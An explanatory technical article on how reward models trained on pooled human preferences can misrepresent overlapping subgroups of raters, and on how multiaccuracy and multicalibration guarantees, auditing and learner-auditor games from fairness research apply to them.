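# Multicalibration and related guarantees for reward models across overlapping groups of raters

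## What is a reward model, and what happens to subgroups when raters are pooled?

A reward model scores responses to a prompt and is trained to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. Chatbot developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model then scores as many new ones as the chatbot's training requires. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

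The raters who make the comparisons often disagree, and some of their disagreement correlates with age, education, country or politics. Standard training still combines their choices into a single score, so a reward model can do well on average and badly for, say, older women without a degree. Multicalibration, a requirement that grew out of work on classifiers from 2018 onwards, is meant to prevent such failures in every one of a large set of overlapping groups at once.

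### From comparisons to a score

A full record of one comparison contains the prompt x, two responses a and b, some features of the rater, and the rater's choice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered its early data. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation.

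Many training sets don't record who the rater was. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), each training record contains only a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one, and the "preference" often comes from a language model acting as judge. PRISM, a public dataset, is an exception because it keeps a stable identifier for each rater. *PEBS* (2026) fits an ordinary pooled reward model to part of PRISM, using 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants in 75 countries. On pairs from participants held out of training, the model picks the response the rater chose 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. We can't determine from this figure alone how much of the remaining 36% is due to disagreement between people, carelessness or a weak model.

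The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each response a positive strength s and assumes that a beats b with probability s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)). If we write each strength as e to the power of a score r, this becomes

P(a preferred to b, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,a) − r(x,b)])).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, points out, so a score on its own has no meaning as a probability. A preference model is the thing that outputs the probability, and a reward model yields one through the difference of its scores. (Bai and colleagues use "preference model" for the scorer itself.)

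Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected, given x).

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave that choice a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and train the combined model until the total loss is low. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still describes this as the most common type of reward model.

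The score then trains the policy, the system that produces the responses. The standard objective rewards the policy for high scores and charges it for drifting away from its starting point:

maximise the average of r(x,y) − β × KL(policy, starting policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two distributions over responses lie apart, and β sets the price of drift. If the optimisation succeeds completely, the new policy gives each response its old probability multiplied by exp(r(x,y)/β), up to a normalising constant. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, draw the consequence that a small gap in score can move a great deal of probability when the charge for drift is low. Leading developers now run many further rounds of training, including rounds on problems with checkable answers, but reward models remain in use where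 quality is a matter of preference.

### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose a prompt has two replies, A and B. Four in five raters come from a population that prefers A with probability 0.7, and the rest come from one that prefers A with probability 0.2. Each rater contributes the same number of comparisons.

Suppose a share q of all comparisons go to A, and let p be the probability that the model gives to A. The average loss is −q log p − (1−q) log(1−p), and setting its derivative to zero gives p = q. So the pooled model ends up at

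0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

The pooled model is off by 0.1 for the majority and by 0.4 for the minority, whose preference it also gets backwards. It scores A 0.41 above B, whereas a model of the majority alone would score A 0.85 above B, and a model of the minority alone would score A 1.39 below B. If we train a policy on the pooled score with β = 0.1, starting from a policy that produces A and B equally often and nothing else, A's odds rise by a factor of exp(0.4055/0.1), or about 58 (0.4055 is A's lead before rounding). The trained policy then produces A 98% of the time, although the raters split 60–40.

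The weights in this average are each group's share of the comparisons, which may differ from its share of the population or of the raters. If the minority made only 5% of the comparisons, the pooled value would be 0.675. It would fall below 0.5 only if they made more than 40%. Comparisons can be spread very unevenly across raters. At an early stage of their project, Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the comparisons.

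The target of 0.60 is the correct probability that a comparison drawn in the same way would go to A, and a policy that must give everyone the same reply needs some compromise. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference". The score reflects an aggregation rule, which the sampling scheme, the treatment of labels and the loss function together determine. Halpern and colleagues note that many pipelines first replace the raters' split on a pair with the majority's verdict. In our example, that changes the target from 0.60 to 1 and removes the minority's choices from the training data.

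With more than two responses, a Bradley–Terry reward model may be unable to match even the raters' average preferences. Suppose raters overall prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C 50% of the time. A mixture of people with different rankings can produce these numbers, but no set of three scores can, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns the first two figures into 69% for A over C. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a free score for every response, the fitted model preserves each response's average win rate against the others. Here A's is 55%. If all pairs occur equally often, the model gives A about 53% against B and 57% against C, which average to 55% but differ from the true 60% and 50%. Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) identified it as the rule reward models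 follow when the data omit something that influences choices, such as the rater's identity. The rule tends to favour responses that are broadly acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate.

How badly can a subgroup fare? Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower bound. Let η be the subgroup's share of the comparisons. Let φ be the parameters of the pooled reward model and φ′ those of a model fitted to the subgroup alone. Then

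distance(φ, φ′) ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D,

where D is an upper limit on the size of the features that the score depends on, and ε measures how distinctive the subgroup is. To get ε, take the subgroup's distance in preferences from some other group j, and subtract the largest distance between j and any of the remaining groups. (For a single pair of replies, distance in preferences is just the difference between the two probabilities.) A subgroup suffers more if its tastes are unusual and if it supplies little of the data.

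Our example has only two groups, so ε is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. In the last step before parameters enter, the proof bounds the error in probability by ε(1 − η). This bound is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the minority and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the majority, exactly equal to the gaps found above.

The lemma assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons in the same proportions will not help, which makes the result more worrying. It also assumes that the score is linear in its features and that some parameter vector reproduces the pooled average on every pair. The three-response case shows that this last assumption can fail, but the bound on probabilities still holds because it requires only the triangle inequality. The bound is vacuous when ε is zero or negative, so it covers only a subgroup that is further from some group j than all the others are. It also does not cover overlapping groups, because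 the lemma puts each rater in exactly one group.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on film reviews with GPT-2, a small language model. They constructed a majority that cared about positive sentiment and a minority that cared about brevity. The policy trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity. *PAFO* (2026) later started from the same premise with real personalisation data. It treats a reward model trained on the full mixed dataset as a model of the majority, and trains it further on minority data to get the minority models.

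### Groups, and three things the word can mean

So far, a group has meant a block of raters. The theory defines a group more broadly, as a set of cases picked out by a yes-or-no rule. A case consists of a rater, a prompt and a pair of responses, and the rule can use features of any of them, such as "the rater is over 65" or "the prompt asks about medicine". Groups may overlap, so one case can belong to a dozen of them. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), which deals with classifiers, defines groups of mortgage applications this way, using the ethnicity, sex and race of applicants and co-applicants.

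The group family G is the collection of groups for which a guarantee must hold at once. A group's mass is its share of the population. The intersection of two groups contains the cases that belong to both, so its mass cannot exceed that of the smaller group. If half of all raters were women, a fifth were over 65 and three fifths had no degree, and these traits were independent, women over 65 without a degree would have a mass of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 6%.

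Papers on "group fairness in reward models" can be about quite different things, so readers can easily mistakenly apply one paper's result to another's problem.

Some studies concern groups of raters, or more generally groups of people whose opinions the model might match. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compares the scores that reward models give to survey answers with the answers that demographic groups gave. A group can also be an intersection of demographic groups.

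Others concern groups of prompts or response pairs. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) groups paper titles and abstracts by the discipline of the people who wrote them, from physics to quantitative finance, and counts a reward model as fair if its average score is equal across eight disciplines. The paper calls these "social groups", but the people in them did not compare any responses.

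Still others concern the people a response talks about. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question, and found systematically low scores for terms that name certain identity groups. Elle also tests for stereotypes about people in the text, in the same paper as the survey comparison.

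If raters of every age and background mark down responses that mention a particular minority, a reward model that correctly predicts all of those raters' scores will reproduce the low scores. Multicalibration across raters does not address that problem. Its groups are defined by who is judging and what they are judging, such as raters over 65 on medical prompts or women comparing a long response with a short one.

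### Calibration for one population

A preference model is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it gives the same probability, the first-listed response wins at about that rate. (Whoever measures this has to settle which response comes first without looking at the choice.) Here are 500 invented comparisons:

| Predicted probability | Pairs | First response chosen | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
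| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |

The model is calibrated at 0.5, underconfident at 0.6 and overconfident at 0.9. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the share of pairs at each prediction, which gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04.

Calibration needs only one rater per pair because it averages across different pairs with the same prediction. For the same reason, it doesn't guarantee that the prediction for any single pair is accurate. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead estimates the population's preference on a pair by averaging several annotations of that pair, but this estimate is very rough with three raters.

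Preference models can pass this test, at least roughly. Bai and colleagues plotted how often their models ranked a pair of responses correctly at each score difference, and compared the results with the curve that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The researchers trusted this result only for responses like those in training, and for users whom their crowdworkers represented well.

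More recent figures vary widely. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE below 3% on the benchmark RM-Bench, after using half of the data to fit a rescaling of the score differences. On another benchmark, RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.18% for its best model and 26.72% for an untuned baseline, so good calibration evidently takes extra work. The RewardBench figures also measure something slightly different, agreement with verified quality labels. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) likewise tests Bradley–Terry reward models against designated correct answers. None of these results show how well the probabilities match the choices of a varied population of raters.

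Even a model with perfect calibration on that population could still be wrong about the minority. Suppose every pair looked like the one with replies A and B above, with A listed first. The pooled model predicts a 0.6 probability that A wins each time, and raters choose A 60% of the time, so the ECE is zero. But the minority, a fifth of the raters, chooses A only 20% of the time.

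## Why is it not enough to check a few fixed categories?

A preference model can pass separate checks on women, men, younger raters and older raters and still be wrong about every combination of gender and age.

Suppose a prompt has a concise reply and a detailed one, and the raters fall into four cells of equal size. The table gives the probability that a rater prefers the concise reply.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
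|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Men | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If each cell supplies the same number of comparisons, the pooled model predicts 0.5. That prediction is correct on average for women, for men and for each age band, but it is off by 0.3 in every cell. Adding each rater's gender and age as inputs won't necessarily help. A model that can only add an effect for gender to an effect for age will estimate both as zero, so it needs a separate term for the combination.

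*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) named this problem "fairness gerrymandering". In its example, a classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race, even though it accepts every black man and no black woman. Electoral gerrymandering means drawing districts to get a desired result, but a training procedure that looks only at the listed categories can produce this outcome by accident.

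### Which groups should be on the list?

With two attributes, the developer can add the four cells to the list, but this becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. A conjunction is a group defined by the values of one or more attributes, such as "women over 65 without a degree". With 12 yes-or-no attributes there are 3¹² − 1 = 531,440 conjunctions, because each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified. Real attributes often have more than two values, which raises the count. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) reports 56,008,799 conjunctions in a US census dataset with 12 protected attributes.

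We can't demand accuracy on every conceivable set of cases either. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. The same problem arises for a preference model. If we group together all the comparisons in which the rater happened to choose the concise reply, the choice rate in that group is 1, and a prediction of 0.5 looks far off only because we used the outcome to define the group.

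So the group family G has to consist of rules on features, chosen without looking at the outcomes, and it can't be too rich. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can split into members and non-members in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives good estimates for all the groups at once, even if there are infinitely many.

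### A definition that weights groups by size

Kearns and colleagues require the following of a classifier, for every group g in the family:

mass of g × |acceptance rate overall − acceptance rate in g| ≤ γ.

This condition is called statistical parity subgroup fairness, and γ is the tolerance. A second version replaces acceptance rates with false positive rates, the rates at which the classifier accepts cases whose true label is negative. In this version, the mass of g is the share of the population that is both in g and truly negative.

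The weighting allows larger gaps in smaller groups. With γ = 0.01, a group containing half the population may have a gap of at most 0.02. Women over 65 without a degree, who made up 6% of raters in the earlier illustration, may have a gap of almost 0.17. A group with less than 1% of the population may have any gap.

Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of cases. But the people in the smallest intersections are often the ones a subgroup check should protect. Němeček and colleagues, who use the same measure, concede that neglecting small groups is a real inadequacy, but argue that it is still worth checking the groups that are large enough.

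A preference model's average prediction for a group should match that group's average choice, so equal acceptance rates across groups would be the wrong target. If older men prefer the concise reply and older women don't, a good model should predict different rates for them. If we weight the gap between average prediction and average choice by the group's mass, each cell in the table above scores 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, while each gender and each age band scores zero. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration start from gaps of this kind. The group family, the weighting, and the analysis of how hard it is to find the worst group carry over from the work on classifiers.

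### Finding the worst group is a learning problem

An auditor is a procedure that searches a group family for the group on which a model does worst. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing a family is equivalent to a well-studied problem called weak agnostic learning. There, an algorithm receives labelled examples and a class of yes-or-no rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels noticeably better than random guessing, the algorithm must find a rule that also does better than guessing, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that nobody assumes any rule in the class predicts perfectly.

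To see the connection, take a classifier that accepts exactly half of all people, and treat its decisions as the labels to predict. Let g be a group with mass α whose members have an acceptance rate of 1/2 + β. We guess "accepted" for members of g and "rejected" for everyone else. The correct guesses about members make up α(1/2 + β) of the population. The classifier rejects half of the population, and rejected members account for α(1/2 − β) of it, so the correct guesses about non-members make up 1/2 − α(1/2 − β). The total is

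1/2 + 2αβ.

If the group's acceptance rate is below one half, we swap the guesses. The product αβ is the weighted gap in the definition, so a group with a large weighted gap gives a good prediction rule, and vice versa. In the race and gender example, black men have α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, and the rule "accepted if a black man" is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a rule based on gender alone. The full theorem extends this to searches that succeed only approximately, with some loss in the constants.

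The same arithmetic applies to our four-cell example because raters' choices there also split 50–50 overall. The rule "women under 40 choose the concise reply, everyone else the detailed one" is right with probability 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.65. No rule that uses only gender or only age does better than 0.5. An auditor checking the constant prediction of 0.5 is therefore looking for a rule that predicts raters' choices.

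Learning theorists had already shown that agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case for some very simple classes of rules. Kearns and colleagues use this equivalence to conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can always audit conjunctions or linear threshold groups. A linear threshold group contains everyone whose weighted sum of features exceeds a cut-off. An exhaustive search still works for a short list of attributes, but its running time multiplies with each attribute added.

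A developer's data may not be the worst case. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds separately for each population, so if an ordinary method such as logistic regression or boosting solves the learning problem on a particular dataset, it can also audit that dataset. This is why people audit with heuristics in practice.

A heuristic audit that finds no violation is much less convincing than one that does, because the search may have missed a group, whereas anyone can verify a reported group by computing its gap. Němeček and colleagues tested this with an exact optimisation solver on five datasets from the 2018 census survey of California. They drew samples of 50,000 records and treated the recorded outcomes as a classifier's decisions. Among linear threshold groups, the solver consistently found larger violations than the heuristic auditor of Kearns and colleagues, so a developer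 who relied on the heuristic could have declared a model fair when it wasn't. The solver ran out of time before it could prove that its linear groups were the worst ones, so the true violations may be larger still.

### The learner–auditor game

Finding a bad group doesn't repair the model, and repairing one group can damage another. Kearns and colleagues handle this by setting up a game between two procedures. The learner picks a classifier h, and the auditor picks a group g, or no group at all. If it picks a group, the payoff is

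error of h + C × (weighted gap of h in g − γ),

where C sets the price of a violation. The learner tries to make this number small and the auditor tries to make it large. If no group violates the tolerance, the auditor's best move is to pick none, and only the error remains.

In each round of the simplest version, the learner trains a classifier on data in which the penalty for each mistake depends on the groups the auditor has already picked. The auditor then searches for the group that fares worst under an even mixture of all the classifiers trained so far, and adds it to its picks. The final output is this mixture, which applies one of the trained classifiers, drawn at random, to each case.

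Kearns and colleagues proved a guarantee for a more elaborate version, in which the learner adds random noise to its costs. The final error is within ν of the lowest that any fair mixture could achieve, and every group's weighted gap is at most γ plus a constant multiple of ν. The guarantee assumes that both players can solve their search problems perfectly. The number of rounds is polynomial, equal to 4√n × ln(2/δ) / ν⁴ for n data points and a failure probability of δ, but it comes to about 100 million for n = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and ν = 0.05. They used the simpler version in their experiments, which provably converges only in the limit.

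*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested the simple version on four small real datasets, covering violent crime in US communities, bar exam results, students' grades and adults' incomes. Each dataset had between 396 and 2,053 records. The aim was to equalise false positive rates across groups. Both the classifiers and the groups were linear threshold rules, and the groups used between 3 and 18 protected attributes.

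On the crime data, the unconstrained classifier had a weighted gap of 0.026, equivalent, for example, to a difference of 26 percentage points in a group that makes up 10% of the data. The game brought the weighted gap below 0.005 but raised the error rate from 12% to 16%. The paper describes "mild costs to accuracy" in general, though this increase means a third more mistakes. On the student data, the game removed the measured gap entirely and raised the error rate by about two percentage points.

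The more important comparison was with an algorithm that equalised false positive rates only across single attributes. It did this well, but when the researchers audited its classifiers on subgroups, they found much larger violations than in the game's classifiers on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, the bar exam data, equalising the rates across single attributes nearly equalised them across subgroups too. So gerrymandering sometimes occurs in real data without anyone designing it.

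Kearns and colleagues computed all their results on the training data, so the figures don't measure how the classifiers would treat new people. On the income data, the game had not converged after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers checked their heuristic auditor against a brute-force search of 400 groups, using the crime data with only two protected attributes. In that search, the largest weighted gap fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 over about 1,300 rounds. The experiments tested yes-or-no classifiers and used no preference data.

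### Do real raters differ at the intersections?

The four-cell example matters in practice only if real raters sometimes behave like that. The most detailed evidence comes from people rating the safety of chatbot conversations, which is a different task from comparing two responses but a similar kind of judgement.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Between 60 and 104 raters judged each conversation, from a pool of 252 in the United States and India. In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Only 36% of White raters called this unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters.

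Raw percentages like these can mislead, because one harsh rater or one shocking conversation affects many ratings. So the researchers fitted a multilevel model, which gives each rater and each conversation its own offset and estimates demographic effects on top of those offsets. They fitted one version in which the demographic effects add up and another in which race can interact with gender, age and education, and compared the two.

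With the other factors held constant, neither race nor gender alone clearly shifted the ratings, apart from a mixed "Other" category of seven raters, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation something other than safe, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call it unsafe. Some other interactions are less certain. Among raters with no more than a high school education, Indigenous raters were an estimated 3.12 times more likely than White raters to report content as unsafe, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, and the study had only ten Indigenous raters. The paper is also inconsistent about whether older raters were more or less likely to call a conversation safe, so its conclusions about age are hard to use.

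In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) asked whether the members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. Their index divides agreement inside the group by agreement with everyone else, so a value of 1 means the group label carries no information about agreement. To test significance, they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and checked how often the shuffled profiles produced a value as extreme. Ordinary tests assume that ratings are independent, which they aren't when the same person rates hundreds of items.

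Their first dataset had 350 safety conversations and 104 US raters. It overlaps with the data of Homan and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. The scores for White raters as a whole (0.91), for men and for women were not significant. But White men scored 1.26 and White women 0.75, both significant, so the two groups offset each other in the overall score for White raters. Only the result for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and that group had nine raters.

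The second dataset is more persuasive because it had 4,309 raters from eight world regions, who judged whether social media posts were offensive. Raters from the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) scored 1.002, almost exactly the value for no association. But the 228 raters there between 30 and 50 scored 0.41 and the 104 over 50 scored 2.23, and both results remained significant after the correction. An analyst who looked only at this index for whole regions would have missed them. However, each post had only about 24 raters across all eight regions, so few pairs of people in a single age band will have judged the same post.

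The index measures how much people agree, not what they prefer, so this isn't quite the pattern in the four-cell table. It still shows that a category can look unremarkable because differences between its subgroups cancel out.

### What an audit of reward models found

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) audited nine reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using PRISM, the dataset with rater identifiers described earlier. PRISM participants scored several responses to their own prompts. The researchers used these scores to form pairs of responses and measured how often each reward model put a pair in the same order as the participant. For each demographic attribute, they subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's.

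| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Employment status | 1.3 | 5.3 |

The differences across ethnic groups were statistically significant for all nine models, those across religions and locations for eight, and those across genders for only four. The paper suggests that the people who label preference data may be spread unevenly across the world but fairly evenly across genders, which would fit these results.

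The sizes of these gaps call for some caution because the difference between the best and worst groups tends to grow when an attribute has many categories or very small ones, even if the groups differ only by chance. English proficiency had gaps of up to 11.1 points, yet the differences were significant for only four models. Li and colleagues also used a chi-squared test, which treats pairs as independent although each participant supplied many of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled profiles to avoid that assumption.

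Agreement depends on how united a group is as well as on how well the model predicts its preferences, so a gap in agreement between two groups doesn't necessarily mean the model predicts one of them worse. If one group prefers a reply 80% of the time and another prefers it 60% of the time, a model that predicts both rates exactly will agree with the first group on 80% of choices and with the second on 60%.

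The audit also checked one attribute at a time, so it could not have caught the four-cell pattern. A reward model that scores the concise reply higher would agree with women under 40 and men over 40 on 80% of choices, and with everyone else on 20%. Its agreement with women, men and each age band would be 50%. The reported gap would be zero for both gender and age, while the gap between cells would be 60 points.

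### Do demographics explain enough to matter?

A sceptic could object that demographic attributes explain too little of the variation between raters to justify the effort. The multilevel analysis partly supports this objection. In the additive model of Homan and colleagues, demographics and the phase of data collection together accounted for about 28% of the variation in safety ratings. Offsets for individual raters and conversations brought the total to 60%. The 28% figure overstates the contribution of demographics, because the phase of collection, which determined which conversations people saw, had the largest effect.

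Adding the interactions raised the 28.1% to 29.7% and left the total unchanged. A measure of how well the model would predict new ratings improved by about 25 points on a base of 47,000, and the paper describes the two versions' predictive power as roughly the same. Real safety ratings are far from the extreme case in the four-cell table, where gender and age explain none of the variation in choices separately but 36% of it in combination.

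But explained variation is an average over everyone, so a small group has little effect on it. Suppose women over 65 without a degree, 6% of all raters, choose a reply 20% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 60% of the time. Membership of the group then explains less than 4% of the variation in choices. The pooled model would predict 0.576 for these women, nearly three times the true rate, and would get their preference backwards. A low figure for explained variation can't rule out errors like this, so finding them requires auditing the groups themselves.

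The groups don't have to be demographic. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for any family of yes-or-no rules that includes each group's complement, whatever features the rules use. A developer could define groups by prompt topic, response length, or the rater's earlier choices or stated values. For example, PRISM participants scored from 0 to 100 how much they cared about creativity, factuality and safety in a response. Li and colleagues found that Black participants tended to give creativity higher scores, but a rule such as "scores creativity above 80" directly identifies people who value creativity highly.

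Rules can also combine traits of the rater with traits of the content. Homan and colleagues estimated that the chance of an Indigenous rater calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% to 53% when experts rated its harm as extreme rather than benign. For White raters, the difference was only 11 percentage points. A check on Indigenous raters across all conversations would average over these differences in severity.

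Each richer feature enlarges the family of groups, which makes the search harder and requires more data, and the developer must have recorded the feature. Choosing better groups also does not make their members agree with each other. The nine Asian women in the US safety data scored 0.54 on the index of Prabhakaran and colleagues, which means they agreed with outsiders nearly twice as much as with each other. A model could match that group's average exactly and still be wrong about most of the women in it.

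## What do multiaccuracy and multicalibration require of a preference model?

Multiaccuracy requires a model's average prediction to match the average outcome in every group of the family G. Multicalibration requires the same match separately at each predicted probability, which leaves much less room for errors to cancel. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defined both for predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will repay a mortgage. It appeared at a conference in 2018 as *Multicalibration*. Both definitions carry over to preference models, but multiaccuracy can become trivial to satisfy if we're careless about which response in a pair comes first.

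### The definitions

For one comparison, let Y be 1 if the rater chooses the first-listed response and 0 otherwise. Let f be the model's predicted probability that Y = 1, and let p* be the true probability, given everything on record about the rater, the prompt and the pair of responses. Although p* is never observed, the average of Y over a large set of comparisons is close to the average of p*.

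Multiaccuracy with tolerance α requires, for every group g in G:

|average of (f − Y) over the cases in g| ≤ α.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues called this being "accurate in expectation" and showed that it is a weak requirement. Suppose every case in a group has a true probability of 1/2. A model that predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half has exactly the right average, but each prediction is off by 1/2, the largest error possible.

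Multicalibration requires, for every group g in G and every predicted value v:

|v − average of Y over the cases in g with f = v| ≤ α.

The model in the example fails this, because the first response wins only half the time among the cases with a prediction of 1.

Some predicted values will be too rare to check, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt up to a fraction α of each group from the requirement. In a version designed for algorithms, they sort predictions into intervals of width λ and skip any interval that holds less than a fraction αλ of the group. If α and λ are both 0.1, there are ten intervals and each skipped interval holds less than 1% of the group, so at most a tenth of the group can go unchecked.

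Neither definition requires equal error rates across groups. The same paper gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 0.2 chance on each of ten days in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both. But the forecast for dry days was 0.8 in the first city and only 0.2 in the second. A rule that required equal treatment of all dry days would penalise the forecaster for reporting a real difference between the cities.

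### Error inside a group and error weighted by its size

The definitions above measure the error inside each group. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, take the average over the whole population instead:

|average over all cases of g × (f − Y)| ≤ α,

where g is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. This average equals the group's mass times the error inside the group, the same weighting that Kearns and colleagues used for classifiers.

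So the requirement is again looser for small groups. Suppose a group with 2% of the population chooses the first response 20% of the time, and the model predicts 0.6. The error inside the group is 0.4, but weighted by the group's size it is only 0.008. With a tolerance of 0.01, the model passes even though it predicts the opposite of the group's preference.

The allowed calibration gap is harder to see when the error is squared. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) averages the squared calibration gaps within a group and requires the average to be below α divided by the group's share of the population. With α = 0.01, the limit for the whole population is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.1. For women over 65 without a degree, who make up 6% of the population, the limit is 0.167, or a typical gap of 0.41.

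*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), which applies multicalibration to language models that judge pairs of responses, uses an intermediate scaling. Its tolerance is proportional to the sampling noise expected in each group, so the error allowed inside a group scales with one over the square root of the group's mass. If predictions are similar in both groups, a group with 2% of the mass may have an error five times as large as a group with 50%, compared with 25 times as large under plain weighting by mass.

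We can convert a weighted guarantee into a bound on the error inside each group by setting a minimum group mass. To keep the error below 0.05 in every group with at least 1% of the population, we need a weighted tolerance of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state their results as bounds on the error inside each group, with a lower limit on group mass.

A group's mass also depends on whose comparisons we count. Kim and colleagues note that the reference population can be "aspirational", giving a larger share to people who have suffered discrimination. If a developer raised the earlier 2% group to 20% of the audit data, its weighted error would rise from 0.008 to 0.08 and the model would fail the audit.

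Weighting causes a similar problem across predicted values. Suppose a model spreads its predictions for a group over 1,000 different values, each with 0.1% of the group. If we weight the error at each value by that value's share of the group and report only the largest result, it can't exceed 0.001, even if the model is completely wrong at every value. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by measuring the error at each value relative to the number of cases there. Adding up the weighted errors, as ECE does, also avoids the problem.

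### From overall calibration to the true probability

Suppose every pair has a concise reply followed by a detailed one. Raters are younger or older, prompts are about coding or medicine, and the four combinations are equally common. The groups in G are everyone, younger raters and older raters. The table shows the true rates at which raters choose the concise reply, alongside the predictions of four invented models.

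| | Younger, coding | Younger, medical | Older, coding | Older, medical | Strongest requirement met | Mean squared distance from true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singles out one cell | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Overall calibration | 0.02 |
| Overconfident | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Multiaccuracy | 0.10 |
| Ignores age | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Calibrated multiaccuracy | 0.01 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Multicalibration | 0.05 |
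| True rates | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | All, for any family | 0 |

The model that singles out one cell is right on average at both of its predicted values, but its average prediction for younger raters is 0.6, and they choose the concise reply only half the time. The overconfident model gets the average right for both age groups, but when it predicts 1, the actual rate is 0.7. So neither overall calibration nor multiaccuracy implies the other.

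The model that ignores age is multiaccurate and calibrated overall, a combination called calibrated multiaccuracy. It isn't multicalibrated, because when it predicts 0.7, younger raters choose the concise reply 80% of the time and older raters 60%. On medical prompts, its errors for each age group are in the opposite direction, so they cancel in the group's average.

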